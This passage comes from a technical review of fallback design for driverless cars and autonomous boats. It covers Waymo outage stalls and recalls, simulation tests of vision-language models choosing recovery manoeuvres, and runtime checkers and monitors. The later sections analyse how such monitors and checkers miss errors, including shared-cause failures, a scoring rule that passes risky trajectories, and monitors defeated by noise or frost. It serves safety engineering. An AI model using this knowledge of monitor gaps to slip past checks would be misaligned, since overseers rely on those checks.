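**The stopping rule** determined where the cars waited, and therefore the harm per minute, r. A car waiting in the middle of an intersection blocks traffic in several directions, which is worse than the nuisance of a car waiting at the kerb. The location matters even when remote workers respond quickly, because a one-minute wait can hold up an ambulance.

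The confirmation step increased the number of stops. Waymo introduced it as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, it made cars wait for permission to do something they were designed to do by themselves. The 7,000 crossings suggest that many of the requests were unnecessary, though Waymo doesn't say how many of those crossings a human had confirmed.

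**Fleet size** lengthened the waiting time, T. As a rough illustration, suppose 1,500 cars ask for help at once and 70 remote workers spend one minute on each request. The last car waits more than 21 minutes. The figure of 70 comes from one robotaxi company in the survey discussed below. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars, or how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic. Real requests would arrive over several hours, but the queue grows whenever they arrive faster than people can answer them. Smith adds that some robotaxis blocked others, so freeing one car might have required moving another first.

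The 1,500 stalls and 7,000 crossings show why a fallback that works for one car may fail for a fleet. A mechanical fault usually stops one car, but a blackout can stop hundreds at once, and they all then need help from the same few people. The two figures can't be combined into a failure rate, because one counts cars and the other counts crossings, and a car may have crossed many signals before it stalled.

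A learned model could have helped by choosing a better place to wait, or by judging when it was safe to cross without requesting confirmation. Simpler changes, such as requiring a car to get confirmation before it enters the intersection, might have achieved much of the same. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. This mainly changes when a car stops to request confirmation, and doesn't settle where it should wait if it still has to. When Waymo paused its service, it directed the cars to pull over and park, which many could presumably have done earlier.

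### Other stops in the wrong place

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected eleven reported incidents or patterns of incidents from news coverage, hearings and public documents. They describe it as a small sample and give no rates, so it can't show how often stops cause harm. Stops that prevented a collision would also rarely appear in such sources.

Four of the collection's eleven entries don't fit its one-sided title, because the vehicle moved when it should have stayed put or kept away. These include cars that drove into emergency scenes and one that drove away from police during a traffic stop. Exponent's timeline of the Cruise crash shows that the movement after the stop did the extra damage, although Tandon and colleagues present the crash as a case in which a sudden stop made things worse.

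For four of their cases, the table compares a simple remedy with what a learned choice might have added. The published accounts are brief, so these judgements are tentative.

| Incident | Simple remedy | What a learned choice might have added |
|---|---|---|
| About ten robotaxis stopped together in narrow streets in San Francisco in 2023 and couldn't move | Pull over before stopping, if the car can still drive | Little, if the cars couldn't drive at all |
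| Several robotaxis pulled over in a storm in Austin, Texas, and partly blocked traffic and a ramp | Mark ramps on the map as places not to stop | A free space when the marked places were full |
| A robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in 2026 | Warn the fleet to avoid the area, and make the car easy for responders to move | Recognition of the ambulance, and a way to make room for it |
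| A robotaxi moved forward briefly after San Francisco police had stopped it in 2022 | Stay still until an officer or remote worker releases the car | A better reading of the officer's intentions, with the risk of misreading them |

The case for a learned model is strongest in the ambulance incident, because no map can show in advance where an ambulance will need to pass. Tandon and colleagues report that one neural network recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. But that was under controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures, and a real emergency may involve smoke, darkness and several people waving at once.

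Crash statistics don't capture this kind of harm. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, a crash count doesn't include a patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

### When leaving the stop is the mistake

One way to keep driverless cars from blocking ambulances is to make a stopped car move if it seems to be in the way. Waymo had a feature like this, and it went wrong around school buses. US drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing.

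NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of what happened. The cars had features that kept them from impeding priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus, calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

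The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour. Its remedy was to prevent the car from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus.

This happened in ordinary driving, not a fallback, but it is good evidence about the risks of a flexible choice. Each goal was reasonable, and the feature had been present for some time without causing this behaviour. Then a change to one prediction method altered the balance between the goals. A learned recovery selector would face the same danger after every update, unlike a fixed rule to stay put until the stop arm retracts.

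On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. A software update improved recognition and changed the priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a work zone. This is a sensible response to doubt because a car can avoid both continuing at full speed and stopping among the workers.

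The problem returned in the autumn. The recall documents that Rivers describes list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the last three came after a software update on 6 November meant to reduce such incidents. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

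On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones (quoted in MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Before service can resume, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

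The related recall covers all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. At the end of November, Waymo had no final software fix and was keeping the cars off freeways. A better recovery action, learned or fixed, would have done little here, because the cars mostly failed to detect that they were somewhere they shouldn't be. The failure was in the first decision, when to trigger the fallback.

### What regulators did about blocked emergency vehicles

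The California DMV announced new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). From 1 July, police could issue "notices of noncompliance" to companies whose driverless cars break traffic laws, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The rules also let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, with a time limit of two minutes, according to Zhou's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026).

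This order moves part of the decision from the car to the official, who knows where the fire engines are going. A fixed rule or a learned model on board may be unable to determine that. But the order works only if it reaches the car and the car can move, and a blackout could prevent both by overwhelming remote staff or cutting the mobile network. A fleet would therefore need a way to clear the road without waiting for a person to approve each car's move, at least for cars that are still working normally.

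Federal recalls in 2026 dealt mainly with the opposite problem. Besides the two freeway recalls, Waymo recalled cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Another recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty car reached an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road and slowed down but didn't stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*). Stopping before the water would have been the right recovery action, and choosing it didn't require a learned model.

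### The defence of the fixed stop

Supporters of fixed stops can accept that all these incidents happened and still argue that stopping is the best default, partly because it is predictable. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, and this training is more useful if a stopped car always behaves the same way. A firefighter can walk round a car that is certain to stay still, but if the car might move to make room, the firefighter has to guess when and in which direction.

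Low speed also makes stopping safer. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and a collision with it is usually less severe on a slow street than on a fast road. A vehicle's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car arriving from behind at 65 mph carries nearly seven times as much energy as it would at 25 mph. In-lane stops are therefore much easier to justify on quiet city streets than on freeways. Low speed offers only limited protection, though, since the car in the Cruise crash never exceeded 7.7 mph while it dragged the pedestrian.

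The best reply is to plan better stopping places in advance. Brettin and colleagues propose that a vehicle with a remote driver should operate only where it can reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself, using a dedicated system. They are concerned with lost connections, but the principle applies to robotaxis too. A robotaxi shouldn't use a stretch of freeway that has no shoulder if it can't stop safely in its lane. This makes the decision part of route planning, so engineers can examine it without time pressure.

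Planning stopping places in advance could have prevented some of the bad stops. A company could use a map to rule out ramps, fire station exits and intersections as waiting places, and decide before a blackout where its cars should park. This wouldn't have helped the pedestrian in the Cruise crash, because the car was trying to reach its planned roadside stop.

To reach a planned stopping place, the car must also keep driving after a fault. If suitable places are 200 m apart, a car that has just passed one must drive nearly 200 m to the next, which takes about 40 seconds at a cautious 5 m/s. A car with one failed camera may manage this, but one that has lost its steering can't and still needs to be able to stop in its lane as a last resort.

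With these additions, the fixed stop becomes three options in order. The car stops at a planned place if it can reach one, at the nearest clear roadside if it can't, and in its lane if neither is possible. A rule can apply that order without a learned selector. But the car still has to judge whether each place is free at that moment, because a lay-by that was empty when engineers mapped it may now be occupied by fire engines.

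## Does a learned choice beat a simple default? Tests in driving and at sea

A learned selector might detect that fire engines fill the lay-by, but it might also move a car that could safely have stayed where it was. Researchers can find out which happens more often by running a learned selector and a fixed default through the same scenes. Few have done so, and the most detailed comparison comes from simulated driving.

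### Braking against AutoAgent0

When the checker in *AutoAgent0* rejects every ordinary trajectory, the vision-language model has fifteen *action primitives* to choose from. These are types of manoeuvre with adjustable settings, ranging from waiting to making a three-point turn or borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle. Once the model has picked one, ordinary software tries different settings within that primitive's limits, and the checker gives each resulting trajectory a score:

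score = C × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2K) / 12

- C is 0 if the checker predicts a collision and 1 if it doesn't.
- D is 1 if the trajectory ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road.
- P is 0 if the car would come too close to hitting a pedestrian, and 1 otherwise.
- T is 1 if the car keeps enough time in hand before any collision, and 0 otherwise.
- E rises from 0 to 1 with progress along the route.
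- K is 1 if the trajectory ends near the centre of a lane, and 0 otherwise.

A trajectory must score at least 0.43 to pass. If none does, the model uses the checker's reasons for rejecting them to pick a different kind of manoeuvre. It gets three attempts before the car brakes, and the braking doesn't need the checker's approval.

The main test used 200 routes in 100 matched pairs. One route in each pair was a familiar kind, and the other added something unusual, such as animals crossing the road. Each version of the system drove all the routes three times. A trip succeeded only if the car finished within 180 seconds without a collision or any other serious violation.

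| Version | Successful trips | Collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Braking as the only recovery action | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Primitive picked at random | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Primitive picked by the vision-language model | 77.0% | 0.125 |
| Full system, with adjustable settings and the checker's reasons | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The second row's results are only partly due to braking, because every version except the first also had the checker and an improved picture of the scene. With the checker and braking but without the improved picture, 60.0% of trips succeeded, with 0.095 collisions per trip. Braking therefore prevented most collisions, but slightly fewer trips succeeded than with the driving model alone. The improved picture raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, more than the 9.4 points that learned recovery added to braking.

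The full system completed more trips than braking but had nearly three times as many collisions. Over 200 trips, braking had about 148 successes and 10 collisions, while the full system had about 167 successes and 29 collisions. That is roughly one extra collision for each extra successful trip. The difference in collisions is unlikely to be due to chance, because over all three runs braking had about 30 and the full system had about 87.

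Whether this is a good exchange depends on the costs. Suppose each failed trip costs F and each collision costs a further C. The total for 200 trips is then

- 52F + 10C with braking;
- 33F + 29C with the full system.

The full system is better only if C is less than F. Scraping a barrier might meet that condition if the alternative is blocking an ambulance, but injuring a pedestrian wouldn't. The paper attributes the extra collisions to moving past blockages, which suggests that many of them involved vehicles or fixed objects. Its collision count weights all collisions equally.

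The fourth row best isolates the model's choice of manoeuvre, because the manoeuvres there had default settings. The model's success rate was three percentage points higher than braking's, a difference chance could explain, and it had two and a half times as many collisions. The checker's reasons helped more, since the model succeeded in 77.3% of trips with three tries but no reasons, and in 83.4% with them. The researchers also adapted AESOP to the simulator and gave it the same primitives, but it succeeded in only 61.3% of trips on a subset of the routes, so a large library of primitives is not enough.

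### Why checked manoeuvres still led to collisions

A menu is strong if every choice in it is safe, and the manoeuvres this checker approves don't meet that standard. The version that picked a primitive and searched its settings, but was allowed only one attempt, had 0.200 collisions per trip, four times the rate for braking.

The scoring rule helps explain this. If a trajectory leaves too little time before a possible collision with another vehicle, T is 0, but the score can reach 7/12, or about 0.58, and pass. The collision check also covers only the next 1.5 seconds for vehicles and fixed objects, or somewhat longer if the car needs more time to stop. Passing an obstacle in the next lane takes about six seconds, so the original approval doesn't cover the whole manoeuvre, although other safeguards monitor it as it proceeds.

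The researchers tried stricter pass marks on 34 routes. Raising the mark from 0.43 to 0.60, which makes T compulsory, reduced collisions from two to one but increased the number of trips that ran out of time from two to eight. At 0.84 there were no collisions and twelve timeouts. The counts are noisy, since a mark of 0.45 gave five collisions, but the trend makes sense because a stricter checker rejects more manoeuvres, so the car brakes more often and the system behaves more like the fixed default.

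Better perception would not remove the whole difference. With perfect information about the scene from the simulator, the full system succeeded in 90.3% of trips but still had 0.110 collisions per trip, more than twice as many as braking with imperfect information.

### What the simulator's scores leave out

The simulator paused while the vision-language model generated its answer. Claude Opus 5, the model used in the main tests, took a median of 4.7 seconds to answer, and a car at 15 m/s would travel about 70 m in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results therefore don't demonstrate protection during a real delay of that length.

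The delay matters much less if the car has already stopped, and some of the most convincing recoveries began from a stop. In one test, a vehicle cut in and blocked the lane. Opus 5 tried to pass on the right and failed, then reversed to make room and got through. GPT-6 Astra at first misjudged the other vehicle's motion, but it had chosen to brake and wait, so it had time to correct the mistake. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, kept misreading the scene and collided before it ran out of time.

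A real car could therefore brake at once and consult the model only after stopping. The model would then choose whether and how to move again, which is safer than choosing at speed but still risky, as the Cruise crash showed.

The scores also leave out much of the harm that stopping can do. A car that blocks a junction for a minute and then completes its route counts as a success, and one that never moves again counts as a single failure whether it stopped on a quiet verge or outside a fire station. The simulator may therefore understate the harm from braking as well as the danger of a slow choice.

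Another limitation is that the researchers trained extra detectors for pedestrians and obstacles on sensor data from the same simulator. On a real street, rain and dirt affect the sensors, so the detectors may be less accurate. Since perception accounted for so much of the improvement, this loss of accuracy could matter more than the choice of model.

### A boat that waits for its operator

The nearest equivalent of stopping for a boat is holding position. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) present Semantic Lookout, which picks a short manoeuvre for the time between an alert and a remote operator taking control. They cite early research on automated inland vessels in which operators could need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simple situations. Holding position for that long may be unwise if a boat alongside is on fire.

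A 2024 draft of an international code for autonomous ships shaped the design. Under the draft, a ship that goes outside its operating limits must "enter a predefined fallback state" and notify its operator. The operator must be able to override the automation at any time, and the ship can't change its voyage plan without approval. Christensen and colleagues take this to mean that engineers must define the fallback mode in advance, but a model may choose between approved manoeuvres within it. This reading is reasonable, though a strict regulator could require the manoeuvre to be predefined too.

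The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has since adopted the code at a May 2026 session summarised in DNV's *IMO MSC 111*. The adopted wording may differ from the 2024 draft. The code applies to cargo ships and took effect on a voluntary basis on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Shipowners and regulators therefore have several years of voluntary use to work out how much choice a fallback may involve.

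Semantic Lookout works from a single camera image. A neural network marks which parts of the image are water, and software generates up to fifteen short, straight paths that stay on the water and keep some distance from everything else. A vision-language model is given the image with the paths numbered and picks one, or picks 0 to hold position. The boat follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes over. If the model doesn't answer in time or gives an invalid answer, the boat holds position. The vetting of these paths is only as reliable as the neural network's ability to tell water from obstacles, and it can't account for what a flag or sign means.

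### Forty harbour scenes

The researchers compared the selector with fixed rules on 40 harbour scenes. Ten showed the flag that warns of divers, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a sign such as "keep out". An image generator had added the fires and signs to real photographs. At least eleven people judged each scene, and a choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it.

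The table shows the number of acceptable choices by GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, the best model tested, and by two fixed rules. One rule always holds position, and the other always takes the path furthest to starboard (right).

| Hazard | GPT-5 | Hold position | Keep to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Diver's flag | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Person in the water | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
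| Sign | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| All scenes | 27 of 40 (68%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The 95% confidence intervals are 52–80% for GPT-5, 31–60% for holding position and 35–65% for keeping to starboard. GPT-5 may still have a real advantage even though the intervals overlap, but 40 scenes are too few to be sure.

The 68% is probably also an overestimate, because it is the best result from 21 combinations of model and setting. The median combination made 19 acceptable choices, one more than holding position and one fewer than keeping to starboard. GPT-5 scored only 55% on its high reasoning setting, so extra reasoning didn't reliably help.

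The breakdown by hazard suggests a simpler design, in which the model recognises the hazard and a rule written in advance chooses the action. A rule that keeps to starboard for flags and people in the water, and holds position for fires and signs, would also have produced 27 acceptable choices, although this particular rule was devised after the results were known.

This division of labour would suit the models, because they described hazards better than they chose paths. Christensen and colleagues scored each description from 0 to 1 for the hazard, its implications and the general response. GPT-5 on its low setting scored 0.85. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83, but its chosen paths did no better than a rule of holding position. Its totals matched that rule's for every hazard, which suggests that it nearly always chose to stay put. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because only descriptions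 could earn partial credit. GPT-5 on its low setting also judged the descriptions, and it may have favoured its own.

The models are still weak at recognizing the flags, on which GPT-5's description score fell to 0.51. They often mistook a flag for an ordinary buoy, which would lead the simpler design to apply the wrong rule. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

For the fires, the researchers also simulated where each choice would take the boat. After 10 seconds, GPT-5's choices had brought it 0.3 m closer to the fire on average. After 60 seconds, they had moved it 3.5 m further away on average, with results ranging from 0.9 m closer to 19.5 m further away. The gain over holding position was therefore modest and uneven, but continuing ahead would have brought the boat more than 4 m closer.

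GPT-5 on the low setting took about 16 seconds to answer, most of the 20 seconds an operator might need to take control. On the minimal setting it took about 7 seconds and made acceptable choices in 60% of scenes. The comparison assumed that the boat started at rest, so the delay did no harm, but a moving ship would need a safe action to take while the model decided. In five trials on the water, the whole sequence from alert to operator control worked, though a person triggered each alert manually and the model took around 30 seconds to answer.

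### More choice before the emergency stop

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) keeps the last-resort action fixed and gives the system more choice before that action is needed. Two planners each propose a trajectory at every step. One follows hand-written driving rules, and the other is mainly a learned model. A checker rejects any trajectory it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds. If both pass, a hand-written formula picks the better one. If neither passes, the car brakes hard in a straight line, and as in *AutoAgent0*, this braking needs no approval.

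The researchers tested the design in 1,118 simulated scenarios based on real driving data.

| Version | Collisions the car caused | Overall driving score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no checker or emergency stop | 40 | 92.82 |
| Rule-based planner, with checker and stop | 17 | 92.37 |
| Learned planner, with checker and stop | 15 | 93.37 |
| Both planners, with checker and stop | 16 | 94.18 |

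The checker and the emergency stop together prevented most of the collisions. Adding a second planner didn't prevent any more, but it improved the driving without the rise in collisions seen in *AutoAgent0*.

It also made emergency stops rare. The checker rejected the rule-based planner's trajectory in 0.45% of steps and the learned planner's in 0.37%, but it rejected both in only 0.12%. The two planners usually failed at different moments, which is what makes an extra action on a menu valuable.

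The advantage was larger in 80 unusual scenarios, where the combination scored 54.1 and the better planner alone scored 44.05. In the ten of these where the car had to avoid vehicles that had already crashed, each planner alone scored zero, but switching between them scored 29.8. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the result shows that switching between two planners can sometimes handle a situation that neither can handle alone.

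*Mosaic* supports letting a learned model offer an alternative that may make the emergency stop unnecessary. It isn't direct evidence for a learned selector, because its selection formula is hand-written. The collision figures may also make the emergency stop look safer than it is, because they include only collisions classed as the car's fault under the benchmark's rules. If the car braked hard and a lorry hit it from behind, the collision would probably not count.

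### When a choice is worth its mistakes

A learned selector helps when the default would do harm, and it can hurt when the default would have been fine. A simple rule, offered here as an illustration, compares the two. Let

- q be the share of fallbacks in which the default is harmful;
- r be the share of those cases in which the selector avoids the harm;
- e be the share of the other cases in which the selector spoils a good default;
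- L₁ be the average loss from a harmful default;
- L₂ be the average loss when the selector spoils a good one.

The selector does less harm overall if

q·r·L₁ > (1 − q)·e·L₂

and the two sides are equal when

q = e·L₂ / (r·L₁ + e·L₂)

Suppose a driverless car stops in its lane by default. The selector avoids the harm in 60% of the cases where stopping is harmful, but makes a bad move in 5% of the cases where stopping is fine. A bad move may cause a collision, so suppose it does four times as much harm as a harmful stop (L₁ = 1, L₂ = 4). The selector then breaks even with always stopping when q, the share of cases where stopping is harmful, is 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

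| Share of stops that are harmful (q) | Harm avoided per 100 fallbacks | Harm added per 100 fallbacks | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 19 | Default |
| 10% | 6 | 18 | Default |
| 25% | 15 | 15 | Equal |
| 40% | 24 | 12 | Selector |

The same selector is a bad choice on a road where one stop in ten does harm and a good one where four in ten do. The break-even share of harmful stops rises to 40% if a bad move is eight times as bad as a harmful stop. It falls to about 6% if a better checker cuts the selector's error rate from 5% to 1%.

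Published tests tend to overstate q because researchers choose scenes where simple rules fail. Holding position was unacceptable in 22 of the 40 harbour scenes, so q was 55%. If half of all alerts in real use were false alarms in which holding position was harmless, and the other half resembled these scenes, q would be 27.5%. With the car's figures for the other quantities, the selector would then barely be worth using.

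A selector may therefore make sense only where the default is often harmful. Holding position was unacceptable in nine of the ten scenes with a diver's flag but in only three of the ten with a sign. Similarly, a robotaxi might use a learned model when it has stopped on a freeway or near a hospital entrance, and stay stopped on a quiet street.

Operators can estimate q without a learned model by recording how often their current default causes harm. To estimate r and e, they could run the selector in shadow mode and log its proposals. This can reveal obviously bad choices at no risk, but someone still has to judge how each unexecuted manoeuvre would have ended, usually with a simulator that doesn't capture every real condition.

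## Can the check be trusted when the system is already failing?

In the break-even calculation above, a better checker made a learned selector worth using on far more roads. But a fallback usually starts because something has gone wrong, such as fog, a failing camera or an unfamiliar scene, and the same problem may affect the checker. A checker that performs well in ordinary driving could perform worst when the car needs it.

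### Failures with a common cause

Suppose a learned model proposes a dangerous manoeuvre in 1% of fallbacks, and the checker is unable to recognise a dangerous manoeuvre in 1% of fallbacks. If these failures are independent, they coincide in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of fallbacks, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each component's failures come from causes that affect both, such as a blocked sensor. The figure becomes

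0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

which is about eleven times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. If engineers made the checker's other failures ten times rarer, the total would only fall to about 0.0010, so they would do better to look for the shared causes.

These figures also mean the checker misses about 11% of the dangerous manoeuvres the model proposes. A test using dangerous manoeuvres that engineers made up might put the miss rate at 1%.

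Two components can fail together even without a shared part, because some conditions are hard for both. Suppose each fails 0.1% of the time in clear weather and 9.1% of the time in fog, and a tenth of fallbacks happen in fog. Each then fails 1% of the time overall. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, both fail in about 0.08% of fallbacks, eight times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent overall.

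Sensors are the most obvious shared cause of failure. If the checker and the model use the same camera, a smear on the lens can hide a cyclist from both. A second camera solves that problem, but low sun could still dazzle both cameras.

Models that run on separate hardware can still share gaps in their training data. Hodge and colleagues point out that some data for safety-critical systems are too expensive or dangerous to collect. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures. Two teams could therefore train different models on different recordings and still leave out the same emergencies.

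A checker with no learned parts can still inherit mistakes through the world model, the system's record of nearby objects and their movements. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions inevitably carry over into this record. The paper recommends that perception software explicitly report what it can't determine. A checker could then treat an unknown area as occupied, though it would reject more manoeuvres. *AutoAgent0*'s gain from perfect scene information showed that the quality of the record matters a great deal.

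The model and checker may also share a computer, which can crash or run late. Black-box simplex tolerates a late check by continuing with its stored plan, but the program that carries out the plan must keep running.

### Perception Simplex: a checker without learning

Perception Simplex (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) removes some of these shared causes by checking a learned obstacle detector with a simple lidar algorithm. To avoid collisions, the algorithm has to work out how far away an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks, but it doesn't have to tell a lorry from a wall.

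A lidar unit sends out laser beams at several vertical angles. The algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the road, and calculates the slope from each point to the next. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it treats the point as part of an obstacle. Engineers can use the geometry to calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance to guarantee detection.

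This also gives a safe speed. If D is the distance available for stopping, a the braking deceleration and L the longest computing delay, the car can avoid a stationary obstacle at any speed up to

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the researchers' simulator, the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) with braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 m. The lidar had a range of 100 m, but beyond that stopping distance the geometry didn't guarantee that the algorithm would detect the back of an ordinary car.

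The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars. Of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the dataset and ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two.

They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle. In some, they made the learned detector miss the vehicle. Below the safe speed, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked immediately. Above it, there were more collisions than with immediate braking, because the lidar algorithm might detect the vehicle too late.

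These are good results for a narrow task. The guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away, but not a car pulling out from a side road. It also excludes obstacles that are too low, too close or too narrow, and surfaces that absorb the laser light or let it through.

Fog is a more serious problem because it can also trigger the fallback. By the paper's rule of thumb, lidar range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. In haze, the simulated car's lidar would reach about 10 m, and its safe speed would drop to about 12 m/s (44 km/h). In dense fog, the lidar would reach only 1 m. It sits 2.3 m above the road, so its beams wouldn't reach the ground, and the algorithm would have no starting point.

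The car can slow down before that happens if it can determine how far its lidar reaches. The researchers leave detecting fog and smoke to other methods. A checker with known limits is still much better than one with unknown limits, but the system needs a reliable way to tell when it has reached them.

### Synergistic Simplex: what the checker may borrow

Synergistic Simplex uses its learned lane detector to reduce unnecessary braking. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

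Bansal and colleagues prove that this keeps the original guarantee if the borrowed information doesn't come from anything that feeds the detector under supervision. Suppose an image-processing step feeds the learned obstacle detector, and a fault in that step hides a lorry. The lidar algorithm doesn't use the step, so it can still detect the lorry. If engineers let the safety layer use the step too, the fault might reach both layers. If 10% of such faults reached the safety layer and half of those affected the car's plan, 5% of the faults would become dangerous, where none did before.

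The researchers tested the design in ten runs of each scenario, again making the learned driving system overlook an obstacle.

| Design | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the next lane's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driving system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

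In a separate test, the safety layer passed the obstacle's location to a planner, which steered around the obstacle and finished 29 of 39 runs. A good safety layer can therefore sometimes make a stop unnecessary.

The tests assumed working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection. Correct lane detection is doubtful in an emergency. The lane and obstacle outputs were structurally separate, but they came from one driving model and used the same sensor data, so a sensor fault could make both wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover that case.

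### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to detect when a learned model is likely to be wrong and reject its output. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three such monitors on a neural network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended range. Another compared image properties, such as brightness, with those in the training data. The third looked for unusual values inside the network.

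The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images, and the network made an error on about 20% of them. An error could be a missed runway, a false detection or a box that didn't fit the runway closely enough. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position and attitude | 23% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
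| Image properties | 20% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

The image-property monitor caught barely more errors than it would have by rejecting the same number of images at random. With all three monitors in use, the system rejected two images in five, most of which the network had got right. The error rate among the remaining images fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

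When the researchers added the heaviest random noise to the images, the network failed on 82% of them. The monitor that used the network's internal values missed 94% of these errors, probably because the noise had disturbed those values. The image-property monitor caught them all, but only by rejecting every image. It also rejected almost every image under mild noise, when the network was still right about two-thirds of the time.

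Under a medium level of simulated frost, an ordinary fault for a camera, these two monitors together missed 71% of the network's errors.

Rejecting every noisy image may be sensible for a monitor that only has to start a fixed fallback. In a checker, it removes the benefit of a learned recovery, because the system always takes its last-resort action instead. These monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones exist, but Dario and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rates are still too high for safety-critical use.

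A model's own confidence is another possible warning sign, but it is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues report that vision-language models are often poorly calibrated in unfamiliar conditions. A confidence threshold that lets through one error in a hundred on a clear day might let through one in five in fog, while the confidence scores stay the same.

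### Deadlines for a recovery

Some learned controllers need time to adapt, and their early mistakes can trigger the check. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose controller identifies during flight how an actuator has failed. A shield that switches permanently to a safe holding mode can interrupt this controller just before it would have succeeded.

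Shojaei's remedy is a *conformal recovery deadline*, a limit on how long the controller may keep trying before the verified backup takes over. The general method, split conformal prediction, sets such limits from test results. Engineers record the recovery times for n test faults that they didn't use to train the controller, and sort them from shortest to longest. If they accept that a share α of recoveries will take too long, the deadline is the time in position

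k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 test faults and α = 5%, k is 95, so the deadline is the 95th shortest recovery time. The controller has at least a 95% chance of recovering from a new fault before that deadline. In the spacecraft simulations, the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous with the certificate, and the shield still caught cases where it failed to recover.

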